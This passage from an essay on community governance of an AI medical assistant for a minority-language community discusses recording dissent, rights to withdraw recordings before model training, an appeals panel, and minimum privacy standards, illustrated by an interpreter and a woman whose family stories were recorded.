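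The designers should also break down their results by group. Bondi and colleagues cite December 2020, when the United States had a net loss of 140,000 jobs. Women lost 156,000 jobs, while men gained 16,000. The designers could likewise report how many women and men, young and old people, and farm and town residents supported the tool. In a community this small, however, reporting that "one woman under forty objected" might identify her. The usual categories would also omit what distinguishes the woman with the recordings, which is neither her age nor her sex.

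A written record of dissent would include members' reasons without their names. The designers could add, beneath their sentence about what the community wants, that one person would lose paid work and that another does not want outsiders to hear her family's stories. They could then list, next to each software requirement, any objection it leaves unmet. This takes little work and makes it much harder for someone at the supplier to choose "include every recording" without realising that a member had objected.

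Some proposals rely on members being able to leave. Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, imagines communities that each maintain a machine-readable profile of their values. Each user would choose which profiles guide an AI system in a given situation, and a dissatisfied subgroup could "fork" a profile by copying it and changing the parts it rejects. The whole system would operate within fixed rules based on human rights and law. Mayer recognises that power can be unequal within communities and that minorities would need protection. The proposal is untested, but it suits disagreements that separate versions can settle, such as how formally the assistant should address older people.

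Leaving is less useful to the two people with the most to lose. The interpreter can't opt out of a fall in demand for her work. If the woman leaves the association, her stories stay in the recordings, and once the supplier has trained a model on them, removing their influence may require retraining it. A right to leave therefore has to include the right to withdraw recordings, with a deadline before training begins and a clear explanation of what the supplier can still undo afterwards.

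A right of appeal would help members who lost a vote or never got to speak. Mansuri and Rao found that local oversight works best when institutions above the local level also work well, which is a reason to let someone outside the association's leadership hear complaints. The town council could hear them, but a minority community may have good reason to distrust a council that the majority elects. The association could instead choose a small panel, with members from outside its leading families, and limit appeals to a few grounds, such as exclusion from a decision or the use of a family's recordings without permission.

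The panel would also need a minimum standard that no vote could override. *From Utility to Capability* (Das Chowdhury, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, 2022) suggests one for privacy technology. It proposes assessing whether each person has a real opportunity to use a privacy tool, given her education, health, language and circumstances, and comparing the result with basic protections that everyone should have, such as protection against unauthorised disclosure of information. By that standard, giving the woman a consent form in the majority language would not be enough if she could not read it.

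None of these safeguards would give the interpreter her income back, and she has no right to stop her neighbours from speaking to the clinic without her. But once the council knows about her loss, it can do something about it. The assistant will make mistakes in a language with so few recordings, so somebody has to check its medical advice, and the supplier could pay her to do that.
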